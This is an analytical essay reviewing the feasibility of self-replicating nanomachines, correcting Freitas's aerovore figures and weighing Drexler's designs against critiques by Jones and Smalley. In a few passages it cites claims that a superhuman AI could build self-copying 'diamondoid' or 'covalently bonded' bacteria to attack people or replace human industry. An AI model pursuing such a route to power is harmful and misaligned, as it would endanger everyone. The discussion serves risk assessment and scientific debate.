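By the mass formula, a living thing the size of Merkle's assembler should copy itself in about 20 minutes, so his design is some 80 times slower. A 10-kilogram replicator should take about a year instead of the claimed 10 hours, and Drexler's factory is about 5,000 times faster than the formula gives. But a factory of this kind is a huge number of tiny machines working at once, and a kilogram of bacteria can also double in 20 to 40 minutes if every cell gets enough food. The difficulty is supplying all the machines with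 materials and power and removing the heat.

Phoenix did work on that problem. He estimated that his factory would use 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, and that just under 2 litres a second of fluid carrying ice capsules could cool it. His weakest number is the three-hour cycle. He took Merkle's 28 hours and assumed that the same machinery could run ten times faster without the pressure pulses. He called the result "plausible, though not defensible", because nobody had designed the fabricator in detail.

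He also estimated how long it would take to grow a full factory from a single assembler. The first 12 doublings would take two cycles each, and the last 44, which need spare parts and computers, would take at least five each. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days. The estimate includes no time for testing or redesign and assumes that each of more than 50 different factories works the first time.

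A blogger, selenite0 (2004), thought the basic design could work but objected that Phoenix had left out the supporting equipment. A new factory is useless without a 200 kW power supply and a cooling plant, and making those could take much longer than making the factory. Phoenix replied that solar collectors could provide the power, but admitted that he had not calculated the mass of the cooling plant. The objection is strong. After 20 doublings there would be about a million factories, which would need 200 gigawatts, so the true doubling time is the time needed to double both the factories and their power stations.

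### The aerovore

All four designs depend on people for feedstock. In a footnote to his article on the personal nanofactory, Freitas warned that adding a unit that makes acetylene from carbon dioxide and water would create a system that turns air into diamond. If someone shrank it to about a micron, it would be an aerovore. He thought the shrinking would be "fairly trivial", but the specification he had published six years earlier suggests it would be very hard.

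Freitas started with the smallest replicator he considered possible, a ball of about 70 million atoms with a radius of 59 nm. Ultraviolet light would soon damage such a small machine, so he added a graphite shield about 215 nm thick. The complete aerovore would be about 550 nm across, a little narrower than an *E. coli* cell, and have a mass of 1.7×10^-16 kilograms. The shield would make up 99 per cent of its volume.

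He chose the thickness so that the light would break no more than one bond in the core while the machine made 64 copies. A machine that had to copy itself only once would need 170 nm of graphite, or 115 nm if it could also survive 100 broken bonds. The graphite would protect only the core, and the aerovore's light collectors and gas-binding sites would have to be on the outside, where the ultraviolet is strongest.

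The aerovore would consist only of carbon (62 per cent by weight), nitrogen (28 per cent), oxygen (8 per cent) and hydrogen (2 per cent). No published machine part was made solely of these four elements, known together as CHON. Of the three parts Freitas checked, a fine-positioning device was 91 per cent CHON, a pump 37 per cent and a gear 30 per cent. Most of the rest was silicon and sulphur, which are very rare in air. Freitas wrote that a replicator made almost solely of CHON would be "very difficult" but possible in theory.

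Freitas gave the aerovore a copying time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes, which he calculated from how fast it could collect gas and energy.

He assumed that binding sites cover a tenth of the machine's surface and catch one in every hundred gas molecules that hit them. Carbon is the scarcest element because so little of the air is carbon dioxide. He calculated that a machine with a radius of 1 micron would need 12,300 seconds to collect enough carbon, but his own formula and inputs give about 12 seconds. His answer is too high by a factor of 1,000, the number of litres in a cubic metre, so he probably mixed up the two units. On his assumptions, carbon would arrive far faster than the machine could use it.

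Energy is therefore the real limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of aerovore takes 100 megajoules, so one machine needs about 1.7×10^-8 joules. Half of its surface collects light, at 10 per cent efficiency. In sunlight of 400 watts per square metre this provides about 5×10^-12 watts, and the copying time is

1.7×10^-8 J ÷ 5×10^-12 W ≈ 3,700 seconds

with less rounded inputs. In light of 100 watts per square metre, it is about 14,700 seconds. Freitas rounded his results to 10 seconds per nanometre of radius, and this is how he got 2,750. So the claimed time is shorter than his own energy formula allows, even in his brightest light, and it makes no allowance for night. The 100 megajoules may also be too low, since Phoenix expected his nanofactory to use 500 for each kilogram.

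The arms would also have to work very fast. The aerovore contains about 10 billion atoms, nearly all of them in the shield, so copying it in 2,750 seconds means placing about 3.6 million atoms a second. Freitas's core has two arms, each making about a million placements a second. If they placed one atom at a time, they would need about 5,000 seconds. Placing larger pieces of graphite or using a special machine to make the shield might speed up copying enough, but the paper includes neither.

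### How fast aerovores would spread

To work out how long a single aerovore would take to darken the sky, Freitas defined full opacity as the point at which the machines' shadows add up to the surface area of the Earth. This would take about 2×10^27 aerovores with a total mass of 370 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the mass of carbon in the air. But many of the shadows would overlap, and if the machines were scattered at random, about 37 per cent of the sunlight would still get through.

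He calculated that the machines would reach 1 per cent of full opacity after 1.85 days and full opacity after 2.0 days. But these figures are too low for machines that double every 2,750 seconds. His formula multiplies the copying time by the natural logarithm of the final number of machines, so the population grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each copying time. For doubling, the logarithm should be to base 2.

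| | Growth by a factor of e, as in the paper | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Copying times needed for full opacity | 63 | 91 |
| Time to reach 1% of full opacity | 1.85 days | 2.7 days |
| Time to reach full opacity | 2.0 days | 2.9 days |
| Time between the two | 3.5 hours | 5.1 hours |

Earlier in the paper, Freitas explained that growth by a factor of e requires each new part to start working before the rest of the copy is finished, and that designers would usually find it simpler to finish each copy first. That is the natural assumption for a sealed machine like the aerovore, so about three days is the better figure given his copying time. With the 3,700 seconds from the energy formula, it would be almost four days.

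Neither figure includes the month that machines drifting on the wind would need to cover the Earth from one place, so copies of a single aerovore could not darken the whole sky in three days. To do it that fast, someone would have to release machines at thousands of sites. Starting with 10,000 aerovores would also save 13 doublings, or about 10 hours.

Exponential growth would end when the machines blocked nearly all the sunlight, because they would then be competing for it. Freitas calculated that they would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the air. They would stay aloft that long, since a particle of their size takes 16 years to sink 10 kilometres through still air.

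### Detecting and removing them

Instruments can already detect a 1 per cent drop in sunlight, but this would leave only about five hours before full opacity. Freitas suggested counting particles instead. The dust monitors in microchip factories can detect about 10 particles per cubic metre, so they might find aerovores at less than a hundred-millionth of their final number. If the aerovores doubled every 2,750 seconds, that would be about 20 hours before full opacity. However, the monitors would have to distinguish aerovores from ordinary dust, and even quiet country air has some 20 million dust particles per cubic metre.

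To remove the aerovores, Freitas proposed a fleet of 4.4×10^22 flying robots that could not copy themselves. Each would be about 1 cubic micron in volume and carry a net 110 microns square, with fibres 1 nm thick and holes 460 nm wide. Aircraft or rockets would carry 88 kilograms of robots high above each of a million sites. The nets would then sink through the atmosphere and sweep it clean in about 24 hours. People would also have to deal with aerovores inside animals. At 1 per cent opacity, Freitas expected about 10,000 in each person's lungs.

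The programmer Hal Finney discussed the plan on an internet mailing list soon after the paper came out. Finney (2000) called the aerovore "an amazingly virulent threat" and pointed out that if the nets missed any, the defenders would have to start again. Aerovores could double 31 times in 24 hours of good light, so if one in 3 billion escaped, the population would recover in about that time. Freitas mentioned that nets with 10,000 times as much fibre could sweep the air every 15 minutes, which would be fast enough, but they would have to be built in advance.

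### Finney and Bradbury on the paper

Most of Freitas's paper is about replicators that eat living things. He argued that they would give off so much heat that people would notice them early. If they gave off 100 megajoules per kilogram and warmed the Earth by no more than 4 °C, they would need 20 months to consume the biosphere. If they warmed it to an average of 27 °C, the last 17 doublings would still take about seven months.

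Finney (2000) had raised several objections to this in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, two days before his message on the aerovore. He argued that the 20-month figure only makes sense if the replicators are trying to hide, and that people would surely notice them eating cities long before they noticed the warming. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high. Freitas himself estimated that plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to three weeks. Finney also objected that detecting an attack would not necessarily stop it. Freitas assumed that defenders would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth, but that attackers would be less energy-efficient than grass.

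Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, answered him the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed about the 20 months but defended the 100 megajoules, arguing that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than life, which has had billions of years to improve. Machines can save energy by working slowly, but he knew of no evidence that they could be both efficient and fast. He also thought defenders had an advantage because wrecking a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one.

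Bradbury was right that nobody had a design for the efficient machines Finney feared, but nobody had designed the defences that Freitas's confidence depended on either, as Finney said. Chemistry limits how much greater efficiency could help an aerovore. By Freitas's figures, making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, because the machine has to split the carbon from the oxygen. An aerovore cannot go below this limit, whereas a replicator that eats plants can get energy from its food. Even an aerovore that built with perfect efficiency could copy itself only about three times faster with the same light collectors, and its arms might be too slow to build at that rate.

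Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Freitas thanked for comments on his paper, has described "diamondoid bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He gives them as an example of what an AI much more capable than humans might build to attack people. He does not give their mass, energy use or copying time, so the aerovore is still the closest thing to a worked design. Whether any such machine could sustain these rates on air and sunlight is a separate question.

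### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Phoenix argued that manufacturers do not need free-living replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news release about the paper, summarizes their argument that robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would be more practical than the free-floating, bacteria-sized assemblers Drexler had imagined in 1986.

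Production could still grow exponentially, because factories could make parts for more factories. In Phoenix's 40-day plan, each factory builds another with twice its capacity. Drexler and Phoenix accepted that people could build free-living replicators, "with great difficulty and little incentive", and wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous one.

Their argument about manufacturing is convincing. Drexler's desktop system and Phoenix's nanofactory would produce useful goods without foraging, and a machine is easier to build without the shield, gas collectors and solar cells. Their claim about incentives is weaker, since it applies better to companies and armies than to people who want to cause harm.

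Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, agreed that free-living replicators were unnecessary but objected that somebody might build one anyway. As an example, he quoted the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, Phoenix's own organisation, which had compared irresponsible hobbyists to people who release computer viruses. Freitas wanted a ban on the most dangerous systems, lighter rules for the safer ones, and monitoring to catch anyone who ignored the ban. He opposed stopping all research because he thought this would mainly delay the people working on defences.

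## The case that nanoscale machinery must be soft and wet

Drexler, Merkle and Freitas all keep water away from the working parts of their machines and rely on stiffness to resist thermal noise. The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, thought this made the task harder than necessary. In his book *Soft Machines* (2004), he argued that engineers should use the flexible molecules, sticky surfaces and constant shaking that cells depend on. The chemist Richard Smalley went further and said that self-copying mechanical robots were impossible.

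### Jones's argument

Jones summarized his case in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He agreed with Drexler that cells prove nanoscale machines are possible. But Drexler thought engineers should be able to do much better than cells, because evolution had only soft materials and random changes to work with. Jones answered that soft materials are an advantage at this scale.

Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, published a debate in Nottingham where Jones explained the difference with two laws of motion. Machines in a factory obey Newton's law, F = ma, in which a force F gives a mass m an acceleration a. A nanoscale part in water obeys a form of the Langevin equation:

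γv = F + R(t)

Here v is the part's velocity, γ is its drag coefficient in water, F is the driving force and R(t) is the random force from water molecules hitting the part. The equation omits mass because inertia is negligible compared with drag. A ball 10 nm across, with the density of protein, coasts for only about 10 trillionths of a second, moving a small fraction of an atom's width.

Cells use the random pushes. In self-assembly, molecules with sticky patches bump into each other until matching patches meet. If a wrong match has a binding energy of 5 k_BT and the right match has 20 k_BT, the right match lasts about e^15, or three million, times as long, so wrong pairs keep coming apart while right ones accumulate. Muscle also depends on random pushes, since its proteins change shape when the surrounding water molecules hit them. Such machinery can be very efficient, and Jones put the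 efficiency of ATP synthase at more than 95 per cent.

A stiff machine gets none of these benefits but faces the same forces. Jones's example was the tiny submarine that magazines often show swimming through the bloodstream. Collisions would knock it about and bend its parts, and it would probably stick to the first surface it met. Proteins would also stick to it, as they do to almost anything in the body.

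In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones considered the machines' gears and bearings, whose parts must fit closely. An ordinary workshop can cut a 1-inch part to within one part in 10,000, but a 10 nm part held with a stiffness of 20 N/m shakes by about 0.014 nm, or one part in 700. Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that the tip of an arm can stay within an atom's width of its target, but doubted that this precision was enough for a mechanism with many moving parts. In the simulations he had seen, the software held the mountings still, but real mountings would shake as much as the parts they carry.

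The comparison with a workshop is a little unfair to Drexler. Atoms repel each other gradually, like springs, so molecular parts can press together without the exact gaps that steel parts need. Two parts with the same atoms are also the same size. Jones's point about the mountings is harder to answer without simulating a whole mechanism.

He expected a successful nanoscale robot to look "something like a bacterium". Engineers could put working parts from cells into artificial structures, or copy the cell's methods in synthetic materials.

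### What Jones concedes

Jones wrote in Physics World that he did not think Drexler's approach "fundamentally contradicts any physical laws". But he called it the approach "least likely to deliver results", partly because engineers have no experience of building this way and no big industry is paying them to learn.

Jones also limited his argument to machines that work in water at about 300 K, roughly room temperature. Drexler complained to him by email that waterless machines had never had a chance to evolve. Jones replied that a design can only be the best for a particular environment. He would not rule out stiff machinery at 3 K in a very good vacuum, but he was more interested in ordinary conditions, especially for medicine.

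A reader of Jones's blog pointed out that this left out the most interesting case, a machine that is dry inside and wet outside and runs at room temperature, which is what Drexler and Freitas had designed for. Jones expected trouble at the surface, where proteins would clog the machine's valves and filters and provoke the body's defences. The reader suggested covering the hard shell with a soft coating, which could let oxygen and glucose through because they are much smaller than proteins. These arguments were about the outside of the machine, and Jones had not shown that a dry interior would fail at room temperature.

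In 2008 Jones repeated his criticisms in *IEEE Spectrum*. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called them "research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that stiff motors do not need thermal noise to run and that sealed housings would protect the gears. They saw nothing strange in a machine that needs cleaner conditions to be made than to be used. They also rejected the suggestion that 15 years of intense research had produced little, arguing that nobody had yet done intense research on diamondoid machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle founded, has added Jones's concerns to its list of technical challenges.

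There is so little evidence because little research has been done, but that is no reason to expect success. In the comments under *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones imagined refereeing a proposal for a $50 million development programme. He wrote that he would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

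Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never".

Finney posted long excerpts from the article. Smalley imagined a robot arm that inserts a single atom into a structure. The new atom's bonds depend on the positions of all the atoms nearby, so he reasoned that the robot would need an extra arm to control each of those as well. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he put the number of nearby atoms at 5 to 15, in a region no more than a nanometre wide. Smalley argued that the arms would not fit because their fingers are also made of atoms, and he called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem, which Garfinkel had raised in 1990, was that a lone atom would stick to the arm.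 Smalley concluded that self-copying mechanical robots were "simply not possible in our world".

Freitas and Merkle replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other. The surrounding atoms don't need fingers to hold them, because their existing bonds keep them in place. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had done something similar at Cornell University in 1999, using a scanning tunneling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and attach it to an iron atom, though they had to work at 13 K. Ribosomes also build exact molecules without gripping individual atoms.

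Some combinations of tool and load do have the sticky fingers problem. But a tool can release its load if the load bonds more strongly to the workpiece, and Smalley would have had to show that no useful set of reactions meets this condition.

### The 2003 letters

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler first accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. He wrote that his own assemblers "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". Since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, which he compared to the work of enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) and ribosomes.

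Smalley agreed that a machine with enzymes could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get them, how it would choose the right one and how it would detect a damaged one. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, so such a machine could never make silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wrote, that was "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

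Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Chemists had found in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with just a trace of water, though usually much more slowly. But working in solvents would not help enzymes make steel or diamond, so his larger point still holds.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, because conveyors and arms would control which molecules met. Chemical groups next to the reaction site could perform some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. Holding two molecules in the best position would also speed up their reaction, because they would collide in that position more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected suitable reactions to run about a million times a second and to be as reliable as switches in a computer.

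A rough calculation shows which reactions would be suitable. If the molecules collide 10 trillion times a second and the machine allows a microsecond for each step, they have 10 million chances to react per step. Each collision succeeds with a probability of about e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the reaction's energy barrier.

| Energy barrier | Successes expected in 10 million collisions | Chance that the step fails |
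|---|---|---|
| 10 k_BT | about 450 | effectively zero |
| 13 k_BT | about 23 | about 1 in 7 billion |
| 16 k_BT | about 1.1 | about 1 in 3 |
| 20 k_BT | about 0.02 | about 98 in 100 |

So at this speed, reactions with low barriers would be very reliable, but those with only slightly higher barriers would be useless. The machine could overcome a higher barrier by pushing harder or by waiting longer, which would slow it down. It would also work only if no unwanted reaction at the same spot had a low barrier.

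Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. In his view, many atoms have to move in the right way at once. To guide them, the tool would need a large group of atoms around the reaction site, or "something very much like an enzyme", and this would need a liquid. He thought the reactions Drexler could use would make "a very, very short list".

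Drexler won the argument about fingers, and Smalley effectively dropped it after the first letter. Neither proved his case about the list of reactions. Smalley gave no reason why the list had to be short, while Drexler referred readers to *Nanosystems* and named no set of reactions that would be enough to build a factory. Both also had public opinion in mind. Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of runaway robots, and Drexler warned that the United States would in effect be disarming unilaterally if it neglected the technology.

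### Enzymes, water and redundant arms

Other critics have since developed Smalley's point into a fuller argument. They want to show that no microscopic replicator could work on different principles from life and also outdo it. Their main premises are these:

1. A replicator must pick particular molecules out of a mixture and make them react in only one way. This takes organic molecules that fit their targets closely.
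2. These molecules must change shape. An enzyme closes around its target and later lets go, and by changing shape it can use the energy of one reaction to drive another.
3. A molecule that changes shape relies on weak attractions, which fail when it gets too hot. Some microbes grow at 100 °C, but none could grow at 200 °C.
4. Water is the best liquid for such molecules. It dissolves ions, helps proteins to keep their shape and takes part in the reactions that join and separate biological building blocks.
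5. Without a liquid, the parts of the machine would clump together. A vacuum would leak whenever material came in, and pumping it out again would take too much energy.

If this is right, a replicator needs enzymes in water and something like a ribosome to make them. Adding a stiff arm would only let it build more arms, because the arm would have to hold a floppy enzyme, which would shake too much for the arm to place anything accurately.

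The argument's strength is that its premises support each other. A machine without water cannot use enzymes, so it has to use very reactive fragments of molecules instead. These would attack any stray water or oxygen, so the machine needs a well-sealed interior. The critics also point to corroding metals, scarce elements and mechanical wear.

#### Tools that are not enzymes

Defenders of stiff machines dispute the first two premises by citing tool tips for building diamond. These are small, rigid molecules that carry one or two carbon atoms and do not fold around anything. Even *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* welcomed a tip that Drexler and Damian Allis designed with up-to-date quantum chemistry. Such designs are evidence that some precise reactions do not need an enzyme, although making diamond this way is difficult in practice.

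The critics reply, with good reason, that holding the molecules in position addresses only one cause of slow reactions. It helps when the molecules rarely meet in the right arrangement, but a reaction can also be slow because their bonds must stretch and break before new ones form. Enzymes help with that too, by forming temporary bonds with the molecules partway through the reaction.

A stiff tool can sometimes make up for this by force. A push of one billionth of a newton over 0.1 nm supplies up to 24 k_BT, more than any of the barriers in the table, and a single carbon–carbon bond can transmit that much force without breaking. Drexler's other solution is to start with fragments so reactive that their reactions have almost no barrier. Chemists can do most of the work of making these fragments for a nanofactory, but a free-living replicator would have to make them itself, starting from carbon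 dioxide and water. The enzyme argument is therefore much stronger against the aerovore than against the nanofactory.

In a stiff machine, one reaction can also drive another through a motor, which takes energy from the first reaction and delivers it through a shaft to a tool somewhere else. Drexler's arm would not need the protein-sized position sensors that critics say do not exist, because its controller could calculate the tip's position by counting turns of the drive shafts. It would still need to detect failed reactions or use reactions that almost never fail.

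#### Changing several features at once

Many of the critics' objections apply to a cell with one stiff feature added. For example, reactive fragments would destroy a cell's enzymes, and its loose parts would clump if its interior were dry. But Drexler's machines have no enzymes, and bearings and conveyors hold their parts. Friction could still stop those parts from moving.

Merkle's hydrocarbon assembler combines several changes. Its neon filling removes the need for a vacuum, and its pistons remove the need for fuel molecules to cross the wall. The critics ask how a machine with a diamond shell could divide, since it could not take the shell apart atom by atom at ordinary temperatures, but Merkle's assembler avoids this problem by bursting.

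A stiff machine would still have to take in feedstock without letting in water or oxygen, which *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* presents as one of the main obstacles. Cells have pumps that separate calcium from sodium, but these are flexible and sometimes move the wrong ion. A stiff machine could tolerate far fewer errors. To build a billion-atom copy of itself from molecules that supply two atoms each, it would take in 500 million molecules. If one in a million were the wrong kind, 500 would get inside.

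Drexler's row of sorting wheels could do much better in principle. Five wheels that each let through one wrong molecule in a thousand would together let through one in 10^15, if their errors were independent. But a water molecule that slips past the edge of one wheel may slip past the next in the same way, or travel in the same pocket as the feedstock. Jones asked for a design in molecular detail, but *Nanosystems* has only a sketch.

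#### Long arguments and their conclusions

An argument that needs many premises is weaker than it looks. If five independent premises each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. With ten premises, it is 35 per cent. Some defenders think this is enough to dismiss the critics' conclusion.

This goes too far, because the premises are not independent. If most of what is possible really has occurred in cells, several of the premises are likely to be true together. Some of the objections would also be fatal on their own. If friction or leaks stopped every stiff machine, it would not matter whether enzymes need water. The same arithmetic applies to the defenders' case, since a replicator with ten essential systems, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, also has a 35 per cent chance of working as a whole, although its designers can replace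 a system that fails.

The critics' argument that pumps would use too much energy also shows only that the machines could not compete with living things, not that they are impossible. A nanofactory running on mains electricity would not compete with bacteria for food. It could use a hundred times as much energy per gram of product as a cell and still be worth having if it made something cells cannot, such as a better computer. People already make steel and microchips by methods that would not work for a microbe.

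### What evolution has not built

Much of this dispute depends on how much we can learn from evolution. Jones wrote in Physics World that evolution might not always find the best solution, but that he would be "very surprised" if people could do better. For this reason, he thought people should stop worrying about grey goo.

Living things can make stiff materials. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, make shells of silica, molluscs make shells of calcium carbonate, and bone contains a hard mineral called apatite. Organisms use these materials mainly for support and protection, while flexible proteins do the chemistry. Cells also have motors that carry cargo along tracks, but they let most small molecules drift, because each step of a motor uses fuel. Cells don't waste much energy in copying themselves, either. The physicist Jeremy England calculated in 2013 that a growing *E. coli* cell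 gives off less than six times the minimum heat that physics allows for its growth rate and durability.

However, evolution can only build on what already exists, and the steps along the way usually have to be useful or at least harmless. For example, nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, which sets the amino acid that each three-letter "word" of RNA stands for. A microbe with a different code would resist existing viruses, which rely on their host to read their genes. But changing the meaning of even one word would alter thousands of proteins at once and probably kill the cell. An engineer can rewrite all the genes to match the new code, and biologists have made virus-resistant *E. coli* this way.

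Suppose a new machine needs three new parts, each part takes a thousand attempts to get right, and none is useful without the others. Blind trial and error would have to find all three together, which takes about a billion attempts. An engineer who can test the parts separately needs about 3,000. This exaggerates the difference, since an unfinished machine often has a temporary use that lets it evolve in stages, and engineers cannot always test a part before the rest exists. But it suggests why a sealed, dry factory might never evolve even if it would work, since half of one would be of no use to a cell.

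Freitas and Merkle made the same point by noting that 4.6 billion years of natural evolution had not produced a Boeing 747 until people designed one. Their forecast was less convincing. They suggested that a molecular assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019, based on the 45 years between the first hand-operated replicator made of blocks and the first automatic one, but neither arrived in that period.

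In the debate that Scott and colleagues published, the engineer John Storrs Hall argued from evolution that the laws of physics must favour mechanical engineering at the nanoscale. He observed that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers and ATP synthase has a rotating shaft. A simpler explanation for why cats have no wheels is that blood vessels and nerves cannot cross a joint that keeps turning. Molecular motors have neither, so they avoid this problem. The cell's rotary machines are also flexible proteins in water, so they are evidence that rotation is useful at this scale, but not that stiffness is.

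Evolution's record is therefore strong evidence against small improvements to cells, which natural selection has had many chances to find, but weak evidence against a machine that needs a dry interior, stiff parts and new chemistry all at once. The record is most relevant to the aerovore, which would have to operate in sunlight and open air, where living things have competed for billions of years.

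Even there, a replicator would not have to copy itself faster than living things do. A population's growth rate is its reproduction rate minus its death rate. Some algae can double in about a day and a half in ideal conditions, but they do not fill the oceans, partly because animals eat them and viruses kill them. Machines that nothing could eat or infect might double only once every ten days and still grow from the mass of one bacterium to a million tonnes in a little over two years, but only if the faster-growing algae left them enough light and raw material.

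## The case that crude or mixed designs would be enough

Drexler and Jones disagreed about whether nanoscale machinery should be stiff or soft. Some writers think the answer hardly matters, because something much cruder than a diamondoid nanofactory could still copy itself quickly. An online essay, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, argues this through a series of fallback positions. It claims there are so many possible designs that ruling them all out would amount to proving that life is already close to the best possible machinery. Even if it is, engineers could combine living cells with ordinary machines. If that failed too, robot factories could build more robot factories. The essay argues that any of these would be enough for an advanced AI to replace human industry.

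The cruder designs include micron-scale machines without atomic precision, engineered organisms, cells combined with dry machinery, and fully automated factories. Some of these exist in part, while others are only ideas.

### Machines built so far at the micron scale

Chip makers already shape parts much smaller than a micron without placing atoms one by one. They use lithography, which prints a pattern on a surface and etches away the rest. If a replicator could be made from lithographic parts, building one would not require mechanosynthesis.

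Since the 1980s, engineers have used lithography to make electrostatic micromotors, in which voltages on fixed electrodes pull a rotor round. Wang, Rey and colleagues explain in *Microscopic Geared Mechanisms* (2024) that efforts to shrink gears and motors stalled at about 0.1 millimetres for more than thirty years. Each electrostatic motor needs electrical connections, which take up a lot of space around it.

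Their own gears are driven by light and need no wires. Each driving gear is a ring that turns in water around a pillar, with rows of silicon blocks that deflect light to one side. The deflected light pushes the ring the other way. Most of the rings were 16 microns across, and the smallest was 8. The team used them to drive trains of up to five gears, and a toothed bar that moved a microscopic gold mirror. Friction was a problem even with so few parts. The researchers expected a train's speed to fall in proportion to the number of gears, but it fell faster, probably because each gear added rubbing surfaces. The gears also need very bright light. One test used 35 microwatts per square micron, about 35,000 times the intensity of full sunlight.

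DNA motors are smaller still. In 2022 Hendrik Dietz's group at the Technical University of Munich reported a rotary motor made of folded DNA, with an arm up to about half a micron long. An alternating electric field drove the motor at up to about 250 turns a minute.

The most complete machine of this kind is a robot about the size of a single-celled paramecium. Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, put solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor and about 500 bits of memory on a chip 210 microns wide, 340 long and 50 thick. The robot runs on about 100 billionths of a watt. It has no moving parts, and swims by passing a current through the surrounding liquid, which drags charged particles and water past it. It moves at 3 to 5 microns a second, so it takes one or two minutes to travel its own length. Its electrodes last for months.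 Flashes of light load a program, which the robot then follows without further help. In one experiment, robots moved in arcs when the water around them cooled and turned on the spot when they reached somewhere warmer.

The table compares these machines with the five abilities of a free-living replicator: mobility, a protective shell, control, metabolism and fabrication.

| Machine | Size | Power source | Abilities it lacks |
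|---|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic micromotor | about 100 microns | electricity through fixed wires | all five |
| Light-driven gear | 8–16 microns | intense infrared light | all five |
| DNA rotary motor | arm up to about 0.5 microns | alternating electric field | all five |
| Microscopic robot | 210 × 340 × 50 microns | light from an LED | metabolism, fabrication, and a shell for use outdoors |

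None of these machines makes anything. The robot's circuits came from a commercial chip plant billions of times larger than the robot. Lassiter and colleagues expect mass production to bring the cost below a cent per robot, but the robots still wouldn't copy themselves.

The robot is also short of memory and power. The DNA of *E. coli* holds about 9 million bits, some 18,000 times as much as the robot's memory. The designers think a more advanced chip process could increase the memory nearly a hundredfold, but it would still hold far less than the DNA. A silicon chip of this size weighs about 8 millionths of a gram. If copying it took the 100 megajoules per kilogram that Freitas assumed for the aerovore, each copy would need 0.8 joules, and the robot would take more than three months to collect that much energy even if it did nothing else. The robot's volume is also about 40 million times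 that of an aerovore. So far, lithography has produced good evidence that small machines can sense, compute and move, but almost no evidence that they can build things.

### Engineered organisms

Living things already have all five abilities, so another proposal is to redesign them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book on AI risk by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page describes algae as solar-powered factories, about a micron wide, that copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can make other things. In bone, for example, they guide calcium and phosphorus into place to form a hard crystal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a designer much cleverer than people could use ribosomes in ways nobody has thought of.

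A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggested that engineers might grow larger creatures as "biorobots" from air, power and simple feed, since some animal populations can double in one to three days. AI systems running on ordinary computers could control the animals remotely, so the animals would not have to think. The commenter considered this safer exploratory engineering than Drexler's because animals already exist.

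Another commenter objected that this would require much more than animals have been shown to do. Fruit flies breed fast, but they are weak and learn very little that would be useful in a factory. Either millions of fly-sized creatures would have to join into something larger without overheating, or each fly would need abilities that no insect has ever had. One proposal is to give the flies microwave antennas so that a central AI can direct each one. A fly 3 millimetres long has room for an antenna that works at about 25 gigahertz, but it would also need a radio receiver, and no known animal grows one. If each fly had to be fitted with a manufactured receiver, the population could grow only as fast as an electronics factory could make them.

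The proposal is most convincing for products that cells can already make or could make with modest changes, such as fuels, fibres, drugs and timber. A third commenter noted that it offers no obvious way to make computer chips. The commenter who proposed biorobots conceded that early advanced AI might not be capable enough to design them until people had built much more computing hardware, which could take years.

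### “Covalently bonded” machines

Yudkowsky thinks engineers or AI systems could go well beyond existing biology. He used to call his imagined machines "diamondoid bacteria", but now mostly calls them "covalently bonded" bacteria. The old name made readers worry that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically, and he did not want his argument to depend on building one.

He argues that machines could do what bacteria do and be far tougher, because the folds of a protein are held together by what he calls "static cling", meaning van der Waals forces, while diamond has covalent bonds throughout. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* also explains why evolution might not have produced such machines. A mutation in a loosely folded protein often produces a slightly different protein that still works, and natural selection can then improve it. A random change to a tightly bonded structure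 is less likely to produce anything useful.

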